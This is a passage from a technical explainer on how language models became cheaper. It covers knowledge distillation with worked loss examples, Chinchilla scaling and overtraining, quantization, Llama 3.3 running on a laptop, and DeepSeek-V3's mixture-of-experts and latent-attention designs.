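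The correction may be too harsh. LMSYS acknowledged that it only observed votes and ran no experiment, and that longer answers can be better, for example when a model explains its reasoning. In that case the correction removes credit the model earned. It doesn't adjust for refusals, though, so any votes GPT-4o mini gained by refusing less often than its rivals still count toward its score.

Still, later evidence mostly supports the critics. On LMArena's table for coding assistants, where headings and bold text are of little use, GPT-4o mini ranked 13th, behind GPT-4o at 3rd and a later version of Gemini 1.5 Flash at 5th. In a 2025 interview that Willison quoted, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his team had found it "relatively easy" to tune a version of its Llama 4 model to rank near the top of the Arena. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the correction to tone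 and emoji that year, and that version of Llama 4 was one of the models that fell.

### How distillation works

Regardless of the Arena dispute, GPT-4o mini and Flash were far better than the small models of 2023. Google has given distillation as a reason in Flash's case. Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate the outputs of a larger one, and Hassabis (2024) wrote in *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents* that Gemini 1.5 Pro had trained Flash this way.

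A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software uses these probabilities to pick the next token. In ordinary training, the developer feeds the model existing text and scores it on the probability q that it gave to the token that came next, counting all other tokens as wrong. The score, called the loss, is −ln q, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it.

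In distillation, the developer also runs a larger model, the teacher, on the same text. The smaller model, the student, then learns to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities. If the teacher gives token i the probability p_i and the student gives it q_i, the loss is

−(p_1 × ln q_1 + p_2 × ln q_2 + …), summed over the vocabulary.

This is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

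Suppose that a text contains the words "She poured herself a cup of tea", that the models have read as far as "of", and that their vocabulary has just four words. Two students make different predictions:

| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| tea | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| soup | 9% | 15% | 15% |
| gravel | 1% | 5% | 40% |

Only student A gives reasonable probabilities for what people pour into cups. Ordinary training gives both students the same loss on this sentence, −ln 0.4, or 0.92, because both gave "tea" 40%. With the teacher's probabilities as the target, student A's loss is 1.03, close to the lowest possible value of 0.98, and student B's is 2.04.

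The two methods also change student B's scores differently. Training raises or lowers each word's score in proportion to the gap between the target and the student's probability. With "tea" as the only right answer, training raises "tea" by 0.60 and lowers every other word, including "coffee", which student B already underrated. With the teacher's list, it raises "coffee" by 0.45, lowers "gravel" by 0.39 and leaves "tea" unchanged. A student that learned only from text would need many similar sentences, some with "coffee" and some with "tea", to learn the same proportions.

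Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and colleagues. In their example, an image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times greater than its chance of being a carrot. The probabilities that the teacher gives to wrong answers therefore contain much of what it has learned about how things resemble one another.

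When a teacher is very confident, these probabilities are too small to affect the loss. A handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Hinton and his co-authors dealt with this by dividing the model's raw scores z, from which it computes the probabilities, by a number T called the temperature:

probability of option i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + e^(z_2/T) + …)

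At the normal temperature of 1, the digit 2 gets almost all the probability. At a temperature of 20, if 2, 3 and 7 were the only options, 2 would get 54%, 3 would get 27% and 7 would get 19%, so the student can learn how the digits rank. The student trains at the same high temperature and returns to 1 after training.

If the right answers are available too, the student can learn from both. The full loss is then

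(1 − w) × T² × (loss against the teacher, at temperature T) + w × (loss against the right answer, at temperature 1).

The weight w is usually small. A high temperature shrinks the teacher's influence on training by a factor of about T², so multiplying by T² restores the balance.

Hinton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74, which closed about nine-tenths of the gap. The baseline was rather weak, since the smaller network had none of the usual protections against memorizing its training data, and some of those would probably have helped it as well. Another test is harder to explain away. The researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, so that it could learn about 3s only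 from the teacher's probabilities for other digits. After they corrected its reluctance to answer "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. (They chose the size of the correction using the test set itself, which flatters the result a little.)

A third experiment used a speech recognition model similar to the one in Android's voice search. Averaging the predictions of ten copies raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%. A single student the size of one copy, trained to match the average, reached 60.8%, so it kept most of the improvement with about a tenth of the computation.

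### Distillation in a large language model

A real vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, which makes the teacher's lists very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and two bytes per probability, the lists for a trillion tokens of training text would fill 200 petabytes, while the text itself would take up a few terabytes. *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) says that Google reduces this by storing, for each position, an approximation that covers only k tokens of the vocabulary. This still multiplies the training data to store and move by k, but Google considered it worthwhile because distillation improved its small models so much. The same passage confirms that the smaller Gemini 1.5 models used distillation, which is good evidence that Google distilled Flash. It doesn't give the value of k or compare a distilled model with an undistilled one of the same size, and there is no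 public measurement of how much distillation helped Flash.

Distillation also requires running the teacher on the training text. As a rule of thumb, training a model on a token takes about three times as much computation as running it on that token. If the teacher is ten times the student's size, running the teacher takes more than three times as much computation as training the student. A developer can spread this computation over several students by storing the teacher's probabilities and reusing them.

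In a simpler form of distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on it in the ordinary way. In the example above, a teacher that completed the sentence 100 times would write "coffee" about 50 times, "tea" 40 times, "soup" 9 times and "gravel" once. On average, the student learns the same thing as it would from the full list, but it needs many more examples. The advantage is that the developer can choose what the teacher writes about, and can ask for worked solutions and clear explanations that are rare on the web.

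This form of distillation doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities or parameters, so one company's model can learn from another's. On Latent Space's podcast *In the Arena*, the Arena's organizers said they had trained a chatbot on conversations that people shared from ChatGPT. Developers mostly match full probabilities between their own models, and this is simplest when teacher and student split text into the same tokens.

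### Whether OpenAI distilled GPT-4o mini

OpenAI hasn't said how it made GPT-4o mini. Its launch post doesn't mention distillation, and *Mini but Mighty* notes that the company gave no information about the model's architecture or training.

There are some reasons to suspect that OpenAI distilled GPT-4o mini from GPT-4o. OpenAI had released GPT-4o two months earlier, so it had a suitable teacher. The two models share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, which would have made it easy to match their probabilities. OpenAI would also have known that Google was using distillation for Gemini 1.5 Flash, a rival model of about the same class, because Google had said so in May.

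All of this evidence is circumstantial. OpenAI had another good reason to reuse the tokenizer, since it makes text in many languages cheaper to process. A small model can also score well because its developer trained it on more or better text. GPT-4o mini very likely learned something from a larger model's output, given how useful such text is, but whether OpenAI trained it on GPT-4o's full probabilities is not publicly known.

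### The larger model has to come first

Distillation still requires a developer to have an expensive model first. Google needed Gemini 1.5 Pro before it could distill Flash from it, and a list price of 13 cents per million tokens doesn't show what the teacher cost to train. The day after GPT-4o mini came out, Willison quoted Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as saying that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller".

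Karpathy's argument was about training data. Ordinary training asks a model to memorize the internet, he wrote, and examples of good thinking are tangled up there with a mass of facts. A large model can cope with that, and can then rewrite the material in a cleaner form for a smaller one, which might do the same for the next. He expected a small model trained on ideal data to reason very well, though it might lose a little on MMLU because it wouldn't remember all of its chemistry. That resembles GPT-4o mini's results, which were strong on short programming tasks and a few points short of GPT-4 on MMLU. (Its very low score on SimpleQA suggests that the loss of facts was much larger than MMLU shows.)

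The teacher also tends to limit how well the student can perform. In the digit experiment, the student did almost as well as its teacher, and a student that only imitates has no obvious way to do much better. Training it on the right answers as well can help, which is one reason to keep the second term in the loss. But a lab that wants a distilled model to be clearly better than the last one will usually need a better teacher.

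The teacher can be a model that also has other uses. Google was already selling Gemini 1.5 Pro, so some of the cost of training it would have been worth paying even without Flash. A developer can distill the same large model more than once, and other companies can train their own models on text it generates if they can get enough of it.

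## Llama 3.3 70B: a GPT-4-level model on a laptop

Only OpenAI and Google could run GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, but Meta released Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, with open weights on 6 December 2024. A day later, Willison had it running on his laptop, a MacBook Pro with 64 gigabytes of memory, which he had owned since January 2023. In *I can now run a GPT-4 class model on my laptop* (2024), he called the model "genuinely GPT-4 class" and wrote that he had assumed such a model needed a server with one or more chips costing over $40,000 each.

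The same laptop could barely run a GPT-3-level model in March 2023, three days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Willison's post from that week, *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023), describes running the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's first Llama model on it. Meta had reported that the larger version beat GPT-3 on most tests. Within two days someone had the smaller version running on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, at about ten seconds per token.

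Llama 3.3 barely fit in the laptop's memory. On the first attempt it used up all the memory and crashed the laptop, so Willison closed his browser and code editor and tried again. The model then wrote a working web page that finds the thumbnail images of a YouTube video. It also wrote a letter to the mayor of Half Moon Bay, California, but addressed it to a mayor who had left office in 2017. Its drawing of a pelican on a bicycle was poor.

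It produced 8.7 tokens per second, or six or seven words, which is faster than most people read but very slow for bulk work. At the speeds Willison measured, reading a 2,000-token document and writing a 500-token summary would take over a minute and a half, so a million documents would take about three years. His test prompt was short, and the laptop may process long prompts somewhat faster. Fireworks charged 90 cents per million tokens in 2024 for the first 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, so it would have done the job for $2,250, a fortieth of the $90,000 that GPT-4 would have cost. Artificial Analysis' *Llama 3.3 Instruct 70B* now lists a price of 66 cents per million tokens.

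### Its scores beside GPT-4's

The Llama scores below come from Meta's documentation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*. The GPT-4 Turbo scores are also Meta's, from the Llama Team's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The MATH scores cover the full set of problems.

| Test | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
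|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86 | 85.4 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33 | 41.4 | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| HumanEval | 67 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| MATH | – | 64.5 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |

Llama 3.3 beat the original GPT-4 by 17 points on GPQA Diamond and 21 on HumanEval. Meta's two sources differ by one or two points on GPQA for the same Llama models, but Llama 3.3's leads over GPT-4 are far too large to be noise.

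The tie on MMLU is less certain because the two companies tested their models differently. Meta let its models reason before answering, while OpenAI gave GPT-4 five worked examples and asked for the answer directly. When Meta tested Llama 3.1 70B with OpenAI's method, its score fell from 86.0% to 83.6%. Llama 3.3 would probably have lost a similar amount, which would put it slightly below GPT-4.

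Llama 3.3 ranked 19th on LiveBench, an independent test, with 49.8 points, level with the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo and just behind the November GPT-4o, which scored 50.6. It had the highest score of any model on following instructions, which Willison thought probably raised its average. Even so, it's fair to call the model GPT-4-level on most of these tests.

### How much text a model needs

Llama 3.3 has about a twenty-fifth of the 1.8 trillion parameters that GPT-4 reportedly has. It still performs at GPT-4's level largely because Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, far more than researchers had once thought sensible for a model of its size.

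The early advice came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how the loss, the model's error in predicting the next token, fell as they added parameters, text and computation. For a training budget of C operations, they found that the best number of parameters N and the best number of training tokens D grow as

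N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27.

With ten times the budget, a lab should therefore build a model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Labs built much larger models, and most trained them on about 300 billion tokens regardless of size.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at Google's DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they trained models of many sizes, each with the same compute budget. The smallest had too few parameters to use all their text well, and the largest saw too little text, so the loss was lowest somewhere in between. Repeating this for nine budgets gave N ∝ C^0.49 and D ∝ C^0.51, which means size and text should grow about equally. The best ratio is roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

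Much of the disagreement came from the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and models improve a lot as it falls. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for runs of every length, so a model scored partway through still had a high learning rate and did worse than it would have at the end of a short run with its own schedule. This made small amounts of text look less useful than they were. The best runs at low budgets therefore seemed to need a lot of text, and the amount seemed to grow slowly as budgets rose. Many of Kaplan's models were also small, with under 100 million parameters.

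Hoffmann's team tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Training took the same amount of computation as for DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU against Gopher's 60.0%, did better in 51 of the 57 subjects, and cost about a quarter as much per token to serve. This was only one large-scale comparison, but the difference was big.

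The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted Hoffmann's data and found that one of the original fits was wrong, but its own results were still consistent with 20, though one version gave 25.6. Meta's experiments on different text suggested a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens for its largest compute budget, or 41 tokens per parameter.

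| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 1.8 trillion | 26 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 214 |

Erdil gives the switch from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's as one reason the best models stopped growing after GPT-4. But the switch could only happen once, and it doesn't explain why Llama 3.3 70B was trained on 214 tokens per parameter.

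### Overtraining

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's rules give the best model for a training budget. They leave out the cost of using the model afterward, which can be much larger. Serving takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and training takes three times as many. The computation over a model's lifetime is therefore

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T,

where T is the number of tokens that users send and receive. Serving overtakes training once T is more than three times D.

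A smaller parameter count, N, makes every served token cheaper, and a developer can make up for the lost parameters by training on more text. This is called overtraining. An overtrained model still improves with more text, but less than a larger model would have for the same training budget.

For Llama's 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, training takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Meta could have spent the same amount on a larger model:

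| | What Meta did | 20 tokens per parameter | Meta's own fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 230 billion | 165 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 4.6 trillion | 6.4 trillion |
| Operations per token served | 140 billion | 460 billion | 330 billion |
| Memory at 4 bits per parameter | 35 GB | 115 GB | 82 GB |

By the 20-to-1 rule, the larger model would have been slightly better and over three times as expensive to serve. Hoffmann's formula for the loss gives an idea of how much better:

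loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. With the constants from the version of Besiroglu and colleagues' fit that gives 25.6 tokens per parameter, the loss is 1.988 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.970 for the 230-billion-parameter one. On average, the larger model would therefore give the correct next token a probability about 2% higher in relative terms.

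Such a small gap is within the formula's error. With Hoffmann's original constants, the formula puts the smaller model slightly ahead. Meta's models are probably better evidence than the formula. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about as much text as the 70-billion-parameter version, with six times the computation, and scored 2.6 points higher on MMLU. A model with 230 billion parameters and less than a third of the text would very likely have gained less.

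### When overtraining pays

By the same refitted formula, a model with 130 billion parameters trained on 2.6 trillion tokens would have matched Llama's loss with a third of the training computation. Meta's smaller model took an extra 4.3 × 10^24 operations to train but saves 120 billion on every token served, so it would use less computation overall after about 36 trillion tokens. DeepSeek handled 776 billion tokens on the one day in 2025 for which it published figures. At that rate, the savings would offset the extra training in about a month and a half.

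*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) calculates the best model size and amount of training text for many combinations of quality and demand. If a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model trained by Hoffmann's rule and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text. The smaller model takes 28% fewer operations over its lifetime. If demand is low, the larger model is better, because the smaller one doesn't save enough operations in use to make up for its extra training.

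The savings in money come sooner than the savings in operations, because chips generating text spend most of their time fetching parameters. Sardana and colleagues assumed that a chip achieves 50% of its maximum arithmetic in training and 1% when generating text. In their analysis, a 70-billion-parameter model trained by Hoffmann's rule and serving 2 trillion tokens uses only 1.3% more operations than the best alternative of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. The 1% figure is rather pessimistic for a busy provider with large batches, so the true saving may be smaller.

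A developer also has to guess the demand before training starts. The formula may not hold at such high ratios either, because Hoffmann's data came almost entirely from runs with at most about 100 tokens per parameter. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. They trained the smallest on 10,000 tokens per parameter and some of the others on as many as 1,000. All kept improving, which is evidence against an earlier suggestion that a model below a certain size can never catch up with a larger one. But they improved more slowly than a formula fitted only to runs at ordinary ratios would predict, so the break-even point for Llama is probably later than 36 trillion tokens.

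Meta gave the model away, so much of the saving went to the companies that host it and their customers. For laptop owners, the gain was being able to run a GPT-4-level model at all. A 230-billion-parameter model would have needed 115 gigabytes even when compressed, too much for Willison's laptop.

Llama 3's 70B model was the same size as Llama 2 70B, from 2023, but Meta trained it on about eight times as many tokens and chose the text more carefully. Meta used Llama 2 to label web pages as good enough or not, then trained smaller, faster models on those labels to filter the rest. About a quarter of the final mix was mathematics and reasoning, and 17% was code. A new tokenizer fit 24% more English into each token, so the model could process more text with the same computation. The Llama Team credited Llama 3's gains over Llama 2 mainly to better data and more training, since the model's design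 had hardly changed.

The later stages of training also mattered. Hugging Face lists Llama 3.1 70B as the base of Llama 3.3, so the two apparently share the same expensive first stage. But Llama 3.3 scored 88.4% on HumanEval, up from 80.5%, and 77% on MATH, up from 68%, while its MMLU score was unchanged. Meta used more than 25 million synthetic examples in these later stages. It had already used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller Llama 3.1 models, a form of distillation.

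### Quantization

Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. At 16 bits, Llama 3.3 takes up 140 gigabytes, more than twice the memory of Willison's laptop. Quantization let him run it by storing each parameter in fewer bits. At 8 bits the model takes up 70 gigabytes, and at 4 bits about 35.

Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software rounds the parameters. It divides them into small groups and picks a step size for each. For example, if a group contains 0.31, −0.12, 0.70 and 0.04 and the step is 0.1, the software stores the whole numbers 3, −1, 7 and 0. When the model runs, the software multiplies them by the step to get 0.3, −0.1, 0.7 and 0, which are close to the originals.

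One unusually large parameter can make the rest of its group less precise. If the third number were 7.0, the step would have to be about 1, and the other three would all become 0. Smaller groups limit this problem because a large parameter affects fewer others, but each group needs its own step size, which also takes up memory. Some versions also keep the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. One of the two versions that Willison downloaded was 42 gigabytes, or 4.8 bits per parameter.

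Quantization also makes the model faster, because the chip reads less data from memory for each token. At 8.7 tokens per second with 40 gigabytes in use, the laptop read about 350 gigabytes per second, roughly a tenth of the rate an H100 can reach. The same laptop would have produced only 2.5 tokens per second with the 16-bit model, if it had fit in memory. Providers can also gain speed from quantization, and Sardana and colleagues assumed in their cost estimates that providers serve models at 8 bits.

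The rounding probably makes the model somewhat worse. Meta's scores and the LiveBench ranking are for the full model, and Willison warned that the versions on his laptop would likely score lower. He didn't measure the difference, and the claim that a GPT-4-level model ran on a laptop depends partly on how large it was. On HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, the full model was so far ahead of the original GPT-4 that the 4-bit version was very probably ahead too. On MMLU, the full model had no lead, and the laptop version was probably a few points below GPT-4.

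### What it takes now

By July 2025, Willison's laptop could run versions of two Chinese models that were better than those it ran in 2024: Qwen 30B and GLM-4.5 Air, which has 106 billion parameters. But Willison (2025) complained that Meta's Llama 4 models, with 109 and 400 billion parameters, were too big for the machine even after quantization. The smaller Llama 4 model is hardly larger than GLM-4.5 Air. Both would take up more than 50 gigabytes at 4 bits, so whether such a model runs on a 64-gigabyte laptop depends on how far its user is willing to compress it.

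Epoch AI found in 2025 that the performance of the best models reaches consumer hardware within a year. According to a copy of its analysis on Longterm Wiki, one Nvidia RTX 5090, a desktop gaming card that cost under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI compared them on four measures, including GPQA Diamond and Chatbot Arena. For the card, it considered models of up to 40 billion parameters, a size that takes up about 20 gigabytes at 4 bits. Llama 3.3 is too big for the card's 32 gigabytes of memory, but smaller models that fit now perform better.

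GPT-4 was the best model in the world in March 2023, so by this measure gaming cards have been able to run models at its level for some time. Epoch AI cautioned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, and that the delay may be somewhat longer in real use. Even if the delay were twice as long, a gaming card could have run a GPT-4-level model by 2025.

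The evidence for GPT-4-level models on phones is weaker. The investor Tunguz wrote in 2026 that Google's Gemma 4 E4B matches GPT-4o and runs on a phone, and that the number of parameters needed had shrunk by a factor of 450 in 23 months. His comparison uses HumanEval, a poor test for telling such models apart. The factor of 450 also seems to be based on GPT-4o having about 1.8 trillion parameters, nine times Erdil's estimate.

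Owning the hardware rarely saves money for someone who uses it lightly. At Fireworks's price of 90 cents per million tokens, $2,500 would have bought 2.8 billion tokens from a 70-billion-parameter Llama, enough to summarize 1.1 million documents. The better reasons to run a model at home are that it works without an internet connection and that the text never leaves the machine.

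## DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3: large models that use few parameters per token

Llama 3.3 uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token. DeepSeek instead lowered its costs with a mixture of experts, an architecture that uses only a small part of a very large model for each token. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, has 236 billion parameters and uses 21 billion of them per token. DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024, has 671 billion and uses 37 billion. DeepSeek published the design and the parameters of both models.

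In the table below, the scores for V2, V3 and GPT-4o come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and the Arena ratings come from Epoch AI.

| | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86 | 87.2 | 78.2 | 88.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33 | 49.9 | 35.3 | 59.1 |
| SimpleQA | – | 38.2 | 9.0 | 24.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 1186 | 1285 | – | 1318 |
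| Input price | $30 | $5 | $0.14 | $0.27 |
| Output price | $60 | $15 | $0.28 | $1.10 |
| Blended price | $37.50 | $7.50 | $0.18 | $0.48 |
| Summarizing a million documents | $90,000 | $17,500 | $420 | $1,090 |

The table gives the 2024 prices for V2 listed in *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*. V3 cost the same as V2 for its first 45 days, but the table gives the regular prices that DeepSeek (2024) announced for February 2025 onward.

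V2 fell slightly short of GPT-4. It scored 8 points lower on MMLU, and its 2-point lead on GPQA Diamond is too small to be meaningful. V3 clearly beat the original GPT-4 on both tests, at about 1/78 of the blended price, and it beat GPT-4o on most of the tests DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but its MMLU and GPQA scores for GPT-4o match OpenAI's, and V3 scored 57% on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data, close to DeepSeek's figure.

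V3 did much worse than GPT-4o on SimpleQA but better on a Chinese version of the test, scoring 65% against GPT-4o's 59%. A model with 671 billion parameters can store plenty of facts, so the difference probably comes from its training text. This is another reason to be careful about guessing GPT-4o's size from its scores on factual questions.

### How a mixture of experts works

Nearly all language models are Transformers, which process each token in a stack of layers. In V3 there are 61 layers, and a list of 7,168 numbers represents the token as it passes through them. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens. The second, the feed-forward network, processes each token by itself. A mixture of experts replaces this second part with many smaller networks, the experts. In V3, 58 of the layers have 257 experts each. One of them, the shared expert,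 processes every token, and a small component called the router selects from the other 256:

1. The router has a list of numbers e_i for each expert i, as long as the token's own list u. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results and squeezes the total to between 0 and 1, which gives the score s_i = σ(u · e_i).
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. It divides each of the eight scores by their sum, so that they become weights that add up to 1. If it selected only two experts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4.
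4. The selected experts process u, and the layer adds up their outputs according to the weights. It then adds the shared expert's output and u itself, and passes the result to the next layer.

Training sets the router's lists along with the model's other parameters, so nobody decides in advance what each expert is for. The router selects experts again for every token in every layer.

Without some correction, a router may send most tokens to a few experts. The others then learn little, and the chips that hold the busy experts delay the rest. DeepSeek therefore adds a small number b_i to each expert's score when selecting the top eight, but leaves it out of the weights used to combine their outputs. After each training step, it lowers b_i by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by 0.001 for underused ones. When serving the model, DeepSeek also puts copies of the busiest experts on extra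 chips and updates the set of copied experts about every ten minutes.

### Why computation falls but memory does not

Each of V3's experts has 44 million parameters, according to the layer-by-layer count in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). Together, the experts have 656 billion, or 98% of the model. A token uses nine experts in each of the 58 layers, or 23 billion parameters. Attention accounts for most of the other 14 billion active parameters.

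V3 needs 74 billion operations per token, by the rule of 2 operations per active parameter. A dense model of the same total size would need 18 times as many, because it uses all its parameters for every token. The costs below assume an H100 that rents for $2 an hour and does 10^15 operations per second.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Dense model with 671 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per token | 74 billion | 1,342 billion |
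| Cost of the arithmetic, per million tokens | 4 cents | 75 cents |
| Memory at 8 bits per parameter | 671 GB | 671 GB |

Real costs are higher because chips rarely reach full speed. LMSYS ran DeepSeek's model for 20 cents per million output tokens, about five times the minimum in the table.

A dense model of this size would probably be better than V3, so the saving at equal quality is less than 18 times. Llama 3.1 405B may be a fairer comparison. In DeepSeek's tests, it scored about the same as V3 on MMLU and 8 points lower on GPQA Diamond, and it needs 11 times as many operations per token. But Meta and DeepSeek trained their models on different text, so the design may not account for the whole difference.

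These models need enough memory to hold all their parameters because they may use any of their experts for the next token. At 8 bits per parameter, V3's parameters alone take up more memory than eight H100s have. At 16 bits, they need over 1.34 terabytes, according to *FengHuang* (2025).

The design also requires very large batches. If the router selected experts at random, a batch of 32 tokens would use 64% of the experts in a layer, and a batch of 150 would use 99%. With the larger batch, the chips would have to fetch nearly the whole model, but each expert would process only 1/32 of the tokens. A dense model needs about 300 requests per batch to make full use of an H100's arithmetic, so V3 would need about 9,600.

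DeepSeek handles this by spreading V3 over at least 320 chips when it generates output. Each chip holds one expert per layer and usually processes up to 256 tokens at a time. LMSYS got 5.2 times as much output per chip by spreading the experts over 72 chips instead of splitting the model more simply across 16. It credited the gain largely to batches four times as large, which were possible because each chip stored fewer parameters.

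A single user with enough memory benefits too, because the chips fetch only the active parameters. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that V3 runs at almost 20 tokens per second on a server that costs about $10,000 and has one consumer graphics card. That is over twice the speed of Llama 3.3 on Willison's laptop, though V3 is far too large for that laptop.

Using fewer parameters per token also makes training cheaper. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek estimate that training takes 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 394 billion for a dense model with 72 billion parameters. Over V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the total is 3.7 × 10^24 operations, about 60% of what Llama 3.3's main training took. DeepSeek estimated the cost of V3's training at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. According to *DeepSeek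 Ups the Open Weights Ante*, V2 cost over 40% less to train than DeepSeek's previous dense model, which had 67 billion parameters.

### The KV cache and latent attention

DeepSeek used a second technique, multi-head latent attention, to shrink the KV cache, which chips store separately for each user's text. A mixture of experts does not reduce the size of this cache.

Attention works in parallel units called heads. In each head, the model computes three short lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. For a new token, the model compares that token's query with the key of every token so far and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average the tokens' values. In "The cup fell and it broke", a head might give "cup" a large weight when the model processes "it".

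The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the chips store them instead of computing them again. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the size of the store in bytes as

2 × L × h × d × p × n,

where L is the number of layers, h the number of heads, d the length of each key or value, p the bytes per number and n the number of tokens so far. V3 has 61 layers and 128 heads, with keys and values of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, ordinary attention would take 4 megabytes per token. A text of 8,000 tokens would take 32 gigabytes, so an H100 could hold two of them and nothing else.

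Other developers had already reduced the cache by letting several heads share keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, which makes its cache 8 times smaller. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that models with such sharing perform worse than those with ordinary attention.

DeepSeek compresses the keys and values instead. In each layer, V3 multiplies the token's 7,168 numbers by a matrix to produce a list c of 512 numbers, which the chips store. A second matrix, U, can expand c into a head's key, and a third can expand it into the value. DeepSeek trains these matrices with the rest of the model, so the model learns to compress the information its heads use into c.

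Expanding every earlier token's c at each step would be slow, but the software can avoid it. The comparison between a query q and a key is

q · (U c) = (Uᵀ q) · c,

where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped. The software can therefore transform the one new query and compare it with the stored lists directly. This takes more arithmetic than ordinary attention, but chips usually have arithmetic to spare when they generate output. The shortcut doesn't work for information about the tokens' positions, which V3 encodes by rotating the keys, so the chips store another 64 numbers for that, shared by all heads. The total is 576 numbers per layer, or 70 kilobytes per token across the model. V2's cache is almost the same size.

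The table below uses Zhao and colleagues' cache sizes and assumes 8,000 tokens of text per user and 40 gigabytes of free memory.

| Model | Cache per token | Users who fit |
|---|---|---|
| V3, if it had ordinary attention | 4,000 KB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, shared keys and values | 516 KB | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, shared keys and values | 328 KB | 15 |
| V3, latent attention | 70 KB | 71 |

If the chip spends its time reading memory, each step takes about as long with 71 users as with 15. The chip would produce nearly five times as much output with a cache the size of V3's as with one the size of Qwen's. The gain is smaller for short texts, which don't fill the memory.

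How much memory latent attention saves depends on what it is compared with. V3's cache is 57 times smaller than ordinary attention with 128 heads would need, but a developer using ordinary attention would probably choose fewer heads. V2 represents each token with 5,120 numbers, according to the settings in *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026), and an ordinary model of that width would typically have 40 heads. Latent attention needs 5.6% of the memory those 40 heads would use, which is within the 5–13% range given in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translated July 2024 interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. It needs five to seven times less memory than the shared keys and values that rivals actually used.

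### The price war of May 2024

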